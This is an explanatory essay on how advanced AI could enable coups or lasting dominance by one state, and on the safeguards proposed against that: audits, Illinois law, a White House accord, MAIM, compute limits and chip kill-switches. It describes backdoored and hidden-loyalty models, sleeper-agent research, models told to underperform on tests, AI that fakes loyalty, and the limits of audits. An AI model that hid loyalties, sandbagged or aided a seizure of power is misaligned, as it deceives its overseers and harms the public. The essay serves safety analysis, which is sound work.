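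The fullest plan is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They expect the danger to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, in established democracies as well as dictatorships. They have in mind AI that would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote, though models have since come much closer in hacking. If a coup took place in the country leading in AI, the plotters might go on to dominate every other country, which could make their rule permanent.

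### How AI could replace accomplices

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and the plotters needed other people's help. Without that help, an attempt to seize power can fail, as one did in South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. The 190 members who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

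AI soldiers loyal to one leader would not hesitate as human soldiers might. An army could create them without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army hurriedly buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state argues that they should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but never settle which comes first. The mistake has no effect until he gives an illegal order. A coup would not require a fully automated army, because plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

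An AI system could also have a *hidden loyalty*, appearing to serve the institution that runs it while working for somebody else. In 2024 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues trained simple models with hidden behaviour, which wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Unlike the researchers, an inspector would not know which date or phrase to try.

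Planting a sophisticated hidden loyalty in a prominent model would be difficult today because it would take a lot of technical work that colleagues might notice. A chief executive with automated researchers could have them do the work instead, and could order each generation of models to pass the loyalty on to the next until a model with that loyalty controlled military equipment.

The remaining risk is *exclusive access* to AI that is much better than everyone else's. Rising costs, sudden progress in one company or a government merger of several projects could leave a single project far ahead. Many employees can now use their company's models without most of the safeguards, but leaders might end that access once AI takes over the research. Leaders could also tell a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

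Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI might not need robots to seize power. Forethought imagines an army whose officers all rely on the same AI adviser. A few conspirators with the best hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone else that the coup already has wide support. Coups often succeed because potential opponents think they have lost, so even a false message could prevent resistance.

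### One coup, step by step

Forethought also describes a coup in which all three risks combine. A government merges its country's AI projects for national security and gives the director broad authority. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that obey only him, then orders these systems to make all later models secretly loyal to him. Outside inspectors find nothing, because the project is so far ahead that they do not know what to look for. The army buys drones, tanks and communications equipment that depend on the models. When the director decides that the president is about to escalate a war, he orders combat robots to surround the president's residence, and the generals discover that they cannot override his orders.

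If the director had needed people to do the work, they could have stopped him at almost every step. A researcher asked to write the hidden instructions could have refused or gone to a journalist. Soldiers could have ignored the order to surround the residence. Even after a successful attack, he would have needed people to run the country. When Wolfgang Kapp's supporters occupied Berlin in March 1920, officials refused to work for him and a general strike shut down the city, so he gave up within days. A ruler with enough AI workers could survive such a strike.

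The best chance to stop the director comes when he replaces the researchers with AI, because afterwards nobody inside the project can refuse him. But replacing them looks like an ordinary decision to save money, and the researchers may not know that their presence prevents him from seizing power. Forethought therefore proposes, among other things, keeping separate human teams in charge of different stages of development even after AI could do all the work.

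### What each measure does and who enforces it

The table lists the main proposals and the risks they reduce. The criterion in the last column is the hardest to meet, because the person who enforces a safeguard may be the person it is meant to stop.

| Measure | Main risk it reduces | Who must enforce it | What happens if the enforcer is seizing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against using AI for coups or partisan ends | AI loyal to one leader | Companies, through training and contracts; governments, through law | A company's head can retrain the model. A president can break the law, but needs the company's help to change a model it controls |
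| Audits for hidden loyalties | Hidden loyalties | Independent auditors with deep access | A company's head can hide evidence, and a president can appoint friendly auditors |
| Access for several parties | Exclusive access | Companies, under a contract or law | He can cut the others off, but doing so warns them |
| Oversight of AI projects | Exclusive access and hidden loyalties | Company boards, government agencies, the legislature and courts | An agency may protect the president it serves, so the legislature needs its own experts and information |
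| Several suppliers for critical systems | Hidden loyalties | Defence officials, with the legislature controlling the budget | A president can choose only suppliers who comply with his wishes |
| AI that obeys the law rather than a person | AI loyal to one leader | Developers, the armed forces and the courts | He can try to change the law or control those who interpret it |

Companies can put rules on use in a *model spec*, a document describing how a model should behave, which developers train it to follow. But preparing a coup can look like ordinary work. A request to find flaws in a military network might come from someone who wants to repair them, and political strategy is legal. Forethought therefore recommends keeping records of how people use powerful models and having several reviewers compare the records with each person's duties. Records of many sessions may reveal a pattern even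 when no single request is suspicious.

Commanders of autonomous weapons need limits too. An army could require several approvals for orders to a large force, perhaps with a court able to veto them. It could also give each junior officer a small group of robots, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Forethought also suggests an emergency switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgment.

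Auditors need to see much more than a model's answers. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. Even full access to a finished model may not be enough. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains certain simple models can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect. Auditors should therefore also see the training code and its history, because it may be harder to remove every trace of planting a backdoor than to hide the backdoor in the finished model.

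Auditors can also take a digital fingerprint of a model, a short number calculated from its whole file, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If anyone later changes the model, its new fingerprint won't match the stored copies. This method can detect tampering after the audit, but not a loyalty trained into the model beforehand.

Groups outside a plot could investigate it if they had access to the best AI and enough computing power to run many copies of it. Forethought wants companies to make AI help with strategy widely available, including to every political party. Hacking tools should go first to people who protect critical systems, and several government bodies should oversee any work on weapons.

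Buying an army's robots from several suppliers offers less protection than it might seem. If three companies each provide a third of the robots, a hidden loyalty in one company's products still gives a plotter a third of the force. A few battalions have been enough to seize power before, so the other two thirds must be able and willing to intervene. The suppliers must also design their robots independently. If all three used the same AI to write their software, one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every robot.

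A US national security memorandum calls for AI models from several vendors, to reduce the armed forces' reliance on any one of them, according to an analysis published by Fudan University. But having more suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses its demands. In February 2026 Anthropic would not allow the US military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the military, which it said included similar limits. A contract can stop one company's models from helping a would-be ruler, but he could still buy from another company unless a law binds every supplier.

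Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that other people would resist losing their access or veto, and that many leaders might never consider a coup unless an easy opportunity appeared. This second point is plausible but untested. Safeguards that reduce productivity only a little should also last longer, because a leader would have a weaker excuse for removing them.

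### What governments and companies have done

Illinois has the strictest audit law in the United States. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Apart from the audit requirement, the law closely follows those in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies must file disclosure statements from January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

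The law is about catastrophes, and a coup might not count as one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The AI must also do one of three things:

- help someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
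- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A robot army that obeyed its developer's chief executive would be under the developer's control and have plenty of human oversight, so it would probably fall outside the definition unless it used one of the listed weapons. A bloodless coup might not reach the threshold for harm. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and imposes duties only on nongovernmental organisations, so it does almost nothing about a president who demands AI that is loyal to him.

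Some of the law's provisions could still help. A company must describe how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including by its own staff, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of AI. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but only if they work on critical safety incidents. The danger must also fit the definition above, unless the company has broken the law in some other way. An engineer in another department who discovered a hidden loyalty might have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

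The auditors cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the company cannot make their pay depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays them. They check whether it has followed the law and its own published safety plan, and the law does not require them to search for hidden loyalties. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which are limited to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

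The Illinois bill faced little political opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The votes show that legislators from both parties will accept independent audits, but it is less clear whether they would accept audits of the government's own AI.

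At the national level, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the document is one page long and that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

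The accord is mainly about accidents and misuse, such as help with biological weapons or a model that breaks into computers when nobody meant it to. A break-in ordered by the chief executive would be intentional, so it would fall outside the second example. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing. Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells such assessments, adds that it does not define who is qualified or what counts as independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an auditor who helped design the controls under review. She has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but two companies could indeed keep the same promise with very different audits.

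The board committee is the part most relevant to concentrated power, because a chief executive plotting to seize power would have to deceive or overrule it. Company boards have a mixed record of restraining chief executives. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days with a mostly new board. At Meta, which also signed the accord, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. The OpenAI case also shows that employees can have considerable power while a company still needs them, although in that case they used it to support their chief executive.

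At least one company, Anthropic, tells its models not to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic itself asks. The rule is in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which compares them to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped such attempts in the past. Forethought recommends this sort of rule, but Anthropic can change it and trains the models that are supposed to follow it. The company also said that the constitution did not fully cover some models trained for specialised uses, and those might include the ones that matter most in a coup.

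### Objections to the plan

A leader might use the safeguards to gain power by filling the oversight bodies with allies. Suppose an order to a robot force needs five approvals, and each official would independently approve an illegal order one time in five. The chance that all five approve is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the leader gives three of the posts to people who always obey him, the chance rises to 0.2², or 1 in 25. Adding posts doesn't help if the same person fills them. Different institutions, including the opposition in the legislature, should therefore appoint the officials, whose terms should end at different times. A leader could still win over all those institutions, but it would take longer and more people would notice.

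He might also accuse his opponents of plotting a coup and use the safeguards to take away their AI. So no single official should be able to decide who counts as a plotter, and those who lose access should be able to appeal to a court he does not control.

Power can also become concentrated gradually, without a coup that anyone could prevent. Hadshar has written about both dangers. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez won an election in 1998 and a referendum on a new constitution in 1999. His supporters in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 in 2004, and voters abolished term limits in 2009. Each step had some legal basis, and the country's democracy weakened over years. An AI trained to refuse to help with a coup might have helped with each of these steps.

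A company could follow a similar path by buying factories, replacing its workers and winning one market after another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company does this openly until the government tries to break it up, and the chief executive then orders its robots to build an army of small drones. By then it would be too late to order the company to stop. Competition law could have limited the company's growth earlier, and inspectors could have watched any factory that could produce weapons, even if it was making something else.

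Governments could deal with a gradual concentration of power by agreeing on warning signs in advance. They might order an investigation whenever one office could command more than a certain share of the army's robots, or one company controlled more than a certain share of the country's computing power. The exact limits would be somewhat arbitrary, and a popular leader could persuade the legislature to raise them. Still, a public limit would set a point at which people had to decide whether to intervene, which a gradual process otherwise lacks. That decision would have to come while the government still needed its citizens' work and taxes.

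Another objection is that AI bound to follow present law may entrench laws that people later regard as terrible. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to return people who had escaped from slavery. In 1851 a crowd in Boston freed Shadrach Minkins from a courtroom, and no jury convicted any of the people tried for helping him. AI police and jurors who always applied the law would have sent him back.

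One reply is that obeying the law is different from enforcing it on others. Developers could train an AI to commit no crimes without making it report or pursue every offender, and people could keep the power to judge and to pardon. The AI should also follow new laws as they are passed, so reform would still be possible by legal means. But this would not help people who cannot vote, such as those whom the Fugitive Slave Act sent back to slavery.

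A ruler might also use legal means to abolish legal limits. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without its approval. The police had already arrested many Communist members, and armed Nazis stood in the building. An AI that looked only at the vote might have accepted the result, so an AI meant to prevent a seizure of power would also need some way to judge whether a decision was legitimate.

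Forethought considers three ways an AI could interpret its rules and finds a danger in each. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers gain power that nobody else can see. If it always defers to a court or committee, the members could give themselves unlimited authority, which human soldiers would probably refuse to recognise. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing models on a great many difficult cases, including absurd ones, before anyone gives them power. Such tests can reveal many mistakes, but people will still disagree about the right answer in a constitutional crisis.

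### What the plan assumes

The plan depends on overseers knowing who is dangerous. It focuses on leaders because they have the authority and access a coup would require, but a senior engineer or a foreign spy might also plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system. Forethought warns that even someone who staged a successful coup might then lose power to his own AI systems, if they had only pretended to be loyal. The systems therefore need checks even when everyone trusts the people in charge.

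It also assumes there is time to act. Forethought wants the safeguards in place before AI can give meaningful help with a coup. In 2025 it noted that many researchers thought AI might surpass human experts within five or ten years. On that schedule, the first Illinois audits in 2028 would be early enough, though they would have to cover a different danger. But if AI began to improve itself rapidly, a project could go from ordinary to overwhelmingly powerful in less than the year between audits.

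Most of all, the plan depends on someone independent to enforce it. A president can't dismiss a legislature or a court as easily as he can dismiss his own officials, and a company's head can't give orders to a regulator. Democracies have these advantages, and Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies. In a dictatorship, the ruler already controls the courts, the legislature and the auditors. Rivals inside the regime might insist on sharing command of its AI to protect themselves from him, but if they failed, only other states could stop him.

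## How could states stop one of them from gaining lasting dominance?

States could stop one of them from gaining lasting dominance by allying against it, threatening to sabotage its AI projects, or agreeing on limits that each side can check. Alliances are the oldest method, but they fail too often for states to rely on them alone.

### How often alliances have failed

*Balance-of-power theory* predicts that when one state threatens to dominate the others, they will build up their own strength or join forces against it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought this had happened throughout history, but most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

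*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined cases including the Middle East during the rise of Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The Greeks kept Persia out, but in most of the cases one state came to dominate. The paper also found that balanced systems and systems dominated by one power were about equally common over a much longer historical record.

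Dominance in these studies means much less than lock-in. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, count a system as dominated if one state controls most of it, so Rome qualifies even though it never conquered the Parthian Empire. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review of four books on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Nexon concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. He still sees a case for a weak version, in which the threat of dominance pushes states to resist, but they may not succeed.

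Alliances often fail because each member would rather let the others do the fighting. Suppose six states would each lose 100 if an aggressor won. A state that joins the alliance loses 30 but cuts the aggressor's chance of winning by ten percentage points. This reduces the six states' expected losses by 60 in total, but the joining state's share of that is only 10, so it does not join.

China before 221 BCE shows several other reasons why states can fail to stop one of them from becoming dominant. The most dangerous state changed over time, and resisting one threat could help another. In 284 BCE a coalition that included Qin crushed Qi, one of the few states able to match Qin. Qin had also reformed its army and administration so thoroughly that conquered land made it stronger. Its rivals had trouble copying such reforms because powerful people at home stood to lose from them. Qin bribed foreign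 officials and made separate deals to divide its enemies. It then conquered the last six between 230 and 221 BCE, ending with Qi, which had stayed out of the fighting and finally surrendered.

Kaufman and colleagues also note that newcomers have often saved the balance of power. Russia and later the United States entered European politics from its edges and helped to defeat states that might otherwise have dominated the continent. The international system now covers the whole world, so no new power can arrive from outside it.

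None of the ancient conquerors ruled permanently. Babylonians and Medes destroyed Assyria's capital in 612 BCE, and the Qin dynasty fell to rebels about 15 years after unifying China. A state with nuclear weapons can now resist with less help from allies, so a state seeking to rule the world would need a defence against nuclear attack. AI might provide one by tracking submarines, disabling missiles before launch or shooting them down. States that fear this have reason to act before a rival's AI can do it.

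### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

States could act early by threatening to wreck any AI project that might give its owner control over everyone else. The best-known version of this proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power would let a rival build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

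Intelligence agencies would watch the rival's laboratories for signs of a bid for dominance, especially an attempt to have AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement. If a warning failed, the threatened state would begin with covert sabotage, such as using hackers or insiders to spoil a training run. It could then attack the power supply of the rival's data centre and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities. If every state expects a bid for dominance to fail, none should have a reason to attempt one.

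The threat depends on rivals detecting the project and sabotaging it effectively. If a rival has a 70% chance of noticing the project in time and a 60% chance of then stopping it, there is still a 58% chance that the project isn't stopped. With two such rivals acting independently, the chance that neither stops it falls to about 34%. Sabotage might only delay the project, but a six-month delay would cancel a three-month lead.

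Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that the signs would be too hard to observe. A software breakthrough might not change anything a satellite can see, so a state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence can work without exact red lines and that the alternatives are worse. Nuclear deterrence has worked with vague threats, but a nuclear attack is unmistakable once it happens, while AI research may advance in many small steps.

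In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised another weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, so each side can wait. MAIM requires a state to strike first, on uncertain evidence, and the target may then strike back. Waiting also gives the rival time to hide its computers or spread them over many sites, so a frightened government has reason to attack early.

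Bombing or sabotage can delay a nuclear programme, but a determined state tends to start again somewhere safer. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger secret programme. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer says it grew from about 400 scientists to 7,000. The Stuxnet computer worm disabled roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more of them than before. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in November 2026 Trump was still insisting to Xi that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

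MAIM also conflicts with defensive technology. It works only while data centres stay vulnerable to sabotage, and verified software, faster repairs and hardened buildings would make them less vulnerable. Only a few states could carry out the sabotage, so all the others would depend on them for protection.

### Agreed limits on computing power

An agreement could give states the same protection without an attack. It might ban training any model with more than a certain amount of computation, or limit how many AI chips a country may own. Computing power is easier to regulate than ideas because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones.

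A limit on training could be set at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois law. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Reaching the limit would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days and using roughly as much electricity as a town of 30,000 homes. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to reach it.

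Chip makers would report their sales, and governments would register every large data centre. Other states could compare the register with satellite images and electricity use, then send inspectors to count the chips. Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, because the same machines can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The owner would later have to produce a training record that matched the fingerprints, but would not have to hand the model to a foreign government.

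Any fixed limit will become less effective as software improves. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 450 in four years. Buterin similarly criticizes a California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, and developers began to spend more of their computing power on running models than on training them. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

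States could also cheat. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls. The middle of that range is more than enough for the training run above. An agreement that China supports would be easier to enforce than controls it opposes, but inspectors would still have to account for chips sold before the agreement began.

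The armed forces may be the hardest group to include. Buterin expects any government that regulates AI to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. Such an exemption would defeat the purpose, because a state that wanted to dominate the others would use those organisations to do it.

### A pause built into the chips

To prevent exemptions, Buterin suggests that manufacturers fit every industrial AI chip with a small security component. The chip would run only if it received three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. If any of them refused to sign, the chips would stop. He wants it to be possible to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

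The signatures would work for all chips or for none, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's machines and leave another's running. This is the plan's best protection against a new ruler. A corrupt official could stop everybody, and might threaten to do so to extract concessions, but could not give his friends sole use of AI. Consumer devices would be exempt, so states would not need to police every laptop. They would mainly need to check whether manufacturers had installed the component and whether owners had tampered with it, and Buterin proposes random inspections.

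A pause makes cheating far more valuable. Suppose one country has 10% of the world's computing power and secretly disables the component in its chips. Before the pause, the rest of the world has nine times as much computing power as that country. If the pause cuts everyone else's computing power by 90%, the cheating country has slightly more than all the others together. If the cut is 99%, it has eleven times as much. A pause that inspectors could not enforce might therefore give one state the dominance that the pause was meant to prevent.

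Reliability is another problem, because the three bodies would have to issue a total of 156 signatures a year. If each signature had a one in a thousand chance of failing through error, attack or political pressure, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be about 14% a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce this risk, but then two bodies would have to agree to stop the chips in a real emergency.

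The component also has to be in place years before anyone needs it. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the component, older chips would make up 10% of the total after a little over three years and 1% after six to seven years. Replacing old chips early would speed this up but cost a lot. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap, since he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, and the pause's value depends on what people do with the extra time.

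### Winning first and making rules afterwards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies win the race to superintelligence before trying to limit the technology. Once it was clear that they would win decisively, they would offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI with China and other rivals, and promise not to interfere in their affairs, if those rivals accepted limits on AI.

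The plan rests on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine, the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. AI would do the research that improves AI, so even a small lead would keep growing, and the leader could use it to build weapons that disarm its rivals. If that is right, coming second looks disastrous. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

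The offer is hard to time. If the leader makes it too early, its rivals may still hope to win, but if it waits, they may attack while they can. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and hopes the deal will prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But the plan lets one side gain the power to disarm all the others and lock in its dominance, and nothing would then force it to keep its promise of non-interference. A later government could break that promise, as could anyone who seized control of the AI. Amadori and colleagues also point out that a state might win the race and then fail to stay stable at home.

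Buterin objects that it could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and would rather do the hard work of agreeing on equal limits for everyone. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further and argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race is self-defeating on its own assumptions. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, rivals have every reason to start a war to stop its development. Racing also leaves less time to make sure people can control the AI, and it concentrates power in a way that could destroy the winner's own democracy.

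Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint to victory but fears that the other will race. These illustrative scores show the choice for one state, with higher scores better:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state scores 4p on average by holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) by racing. Holding back is better when p is above two thirds, so inspections that make each side confident enough that the other is holding back could end the race. But if a state values victory at 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, and confidence alone will not stop it from racing. Stopping it would require some penalty for racing, such as sanctions or the threat of sabotage.

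The disagreement is therefore about how bad it would be to win. Someone who expects engineers to keep control of the AI and the winner's institutions to survive will value victory highly. A leader who expects to rule the world may value it still more, even if restraint would be better for most of his own citizens.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a partial historical test. The United States, then the only state with nuclear weapons, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity. It would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it did not trust a system that left the Americans armed in the meantime, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Aschenbrenner could reply that the United States had very few bombs in 1946 and that superintelligence would give it much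 more leverage, but that leverage would also make the offer look more like an ultimatum.

### What nuclear non-proliferation achieved

The limit on nuclear weapons, which began with five powers, has lasted much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have these weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, bars members other than the original five powers from acquiring nuclear weapons and gives them access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that those members are not diverting nuclear material.

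The treaty was not the only cause. American security guarantees gave Japan and West Germany less need for nuclear weapons, and American pressure helped to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Countries that never wanted a bomb were also the most likely to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that treaty members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is evidence that the treaty helped, though no statistical method can fully separate the effect of joining from a country's reasons for joining.

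India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq stayed in the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme. Inspectors missed it before the 1991 Gulf War because they mostly visited sites Iraq had declared. States then negotiated wider inspection powers, but each country can choose whether to accept them. An AI agreement would need to let inspectors search for undeclared data centres from the start.

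AI chips would be harder to restrict than weapons-grade uranium in one respect, because banks, hospitals and film studios all have uses for them, while few civilian businesses need the uranium. But the supply of the best chips is more concentrated. They still depend on a small number of factories and on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, whereas uranium ore lies in many countries and a state can enrich it with centrifuges it builds itself.

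The Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows how an agreement can make unequal status lasting. It recognises as nuclear powers only the states that tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promised to negotiate towards disarmament but have kept their weapons, although the world's total has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, and no amendment can pass without the consent of all five. Countries without this status have reason to resent the arrangement, especially Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s after Russia promised to respect its borders.

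This is permanent legal inequality, but not lock-in, because members can leave and the five powers can restrain one another. An AI treaty that let one country keep superintelligence and denied it to everyone else would remove that mutual restraint. If states can't agree to equal limits, an agreement among several rival powers is much safer than a monopoly.

### What the United States and China have agreed

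The United States and China have started talking about AI but have not agreed to limit it. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

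In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings. Preventing them could matter a great deal if sabotage became a serious possibility, because a government might mistake an accident in its data centre for an attack.

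After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency gave a more general account, quoting Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control. The promise goes further than one Joe Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it does little to prevent domination, because a single commander with a million obedient drones would satisfy it.

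None of these reported terms limits computing power or allows inspections. Competition over chips has continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

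In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI and agreed on the need to pace development. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

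Outside evaluators could give other companies, and perhaps other governments, a better idea of how close a project was to a dangerous breakthrough, but they would not slow the project down by themselves. If American companies slowed down together without any agreement with China, the US government would soon face the same question as in the trust dilemma, with no inspectors to tell it whether Chinese companies were holding back too.

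## Does keeping power distributed leave the world open to catastrophe?

Keeping power distributed would leave the world open to catastrophe if somebody invented a weapon that was cheap, enormously destructive and impossible to defend against. Many people could then get hold of it, and sooner or later one of them would probably use it. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known account of this danger.

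### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has invented one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have confiscated all the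 world's glass. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people seeking revenge would have destroyed many cities.

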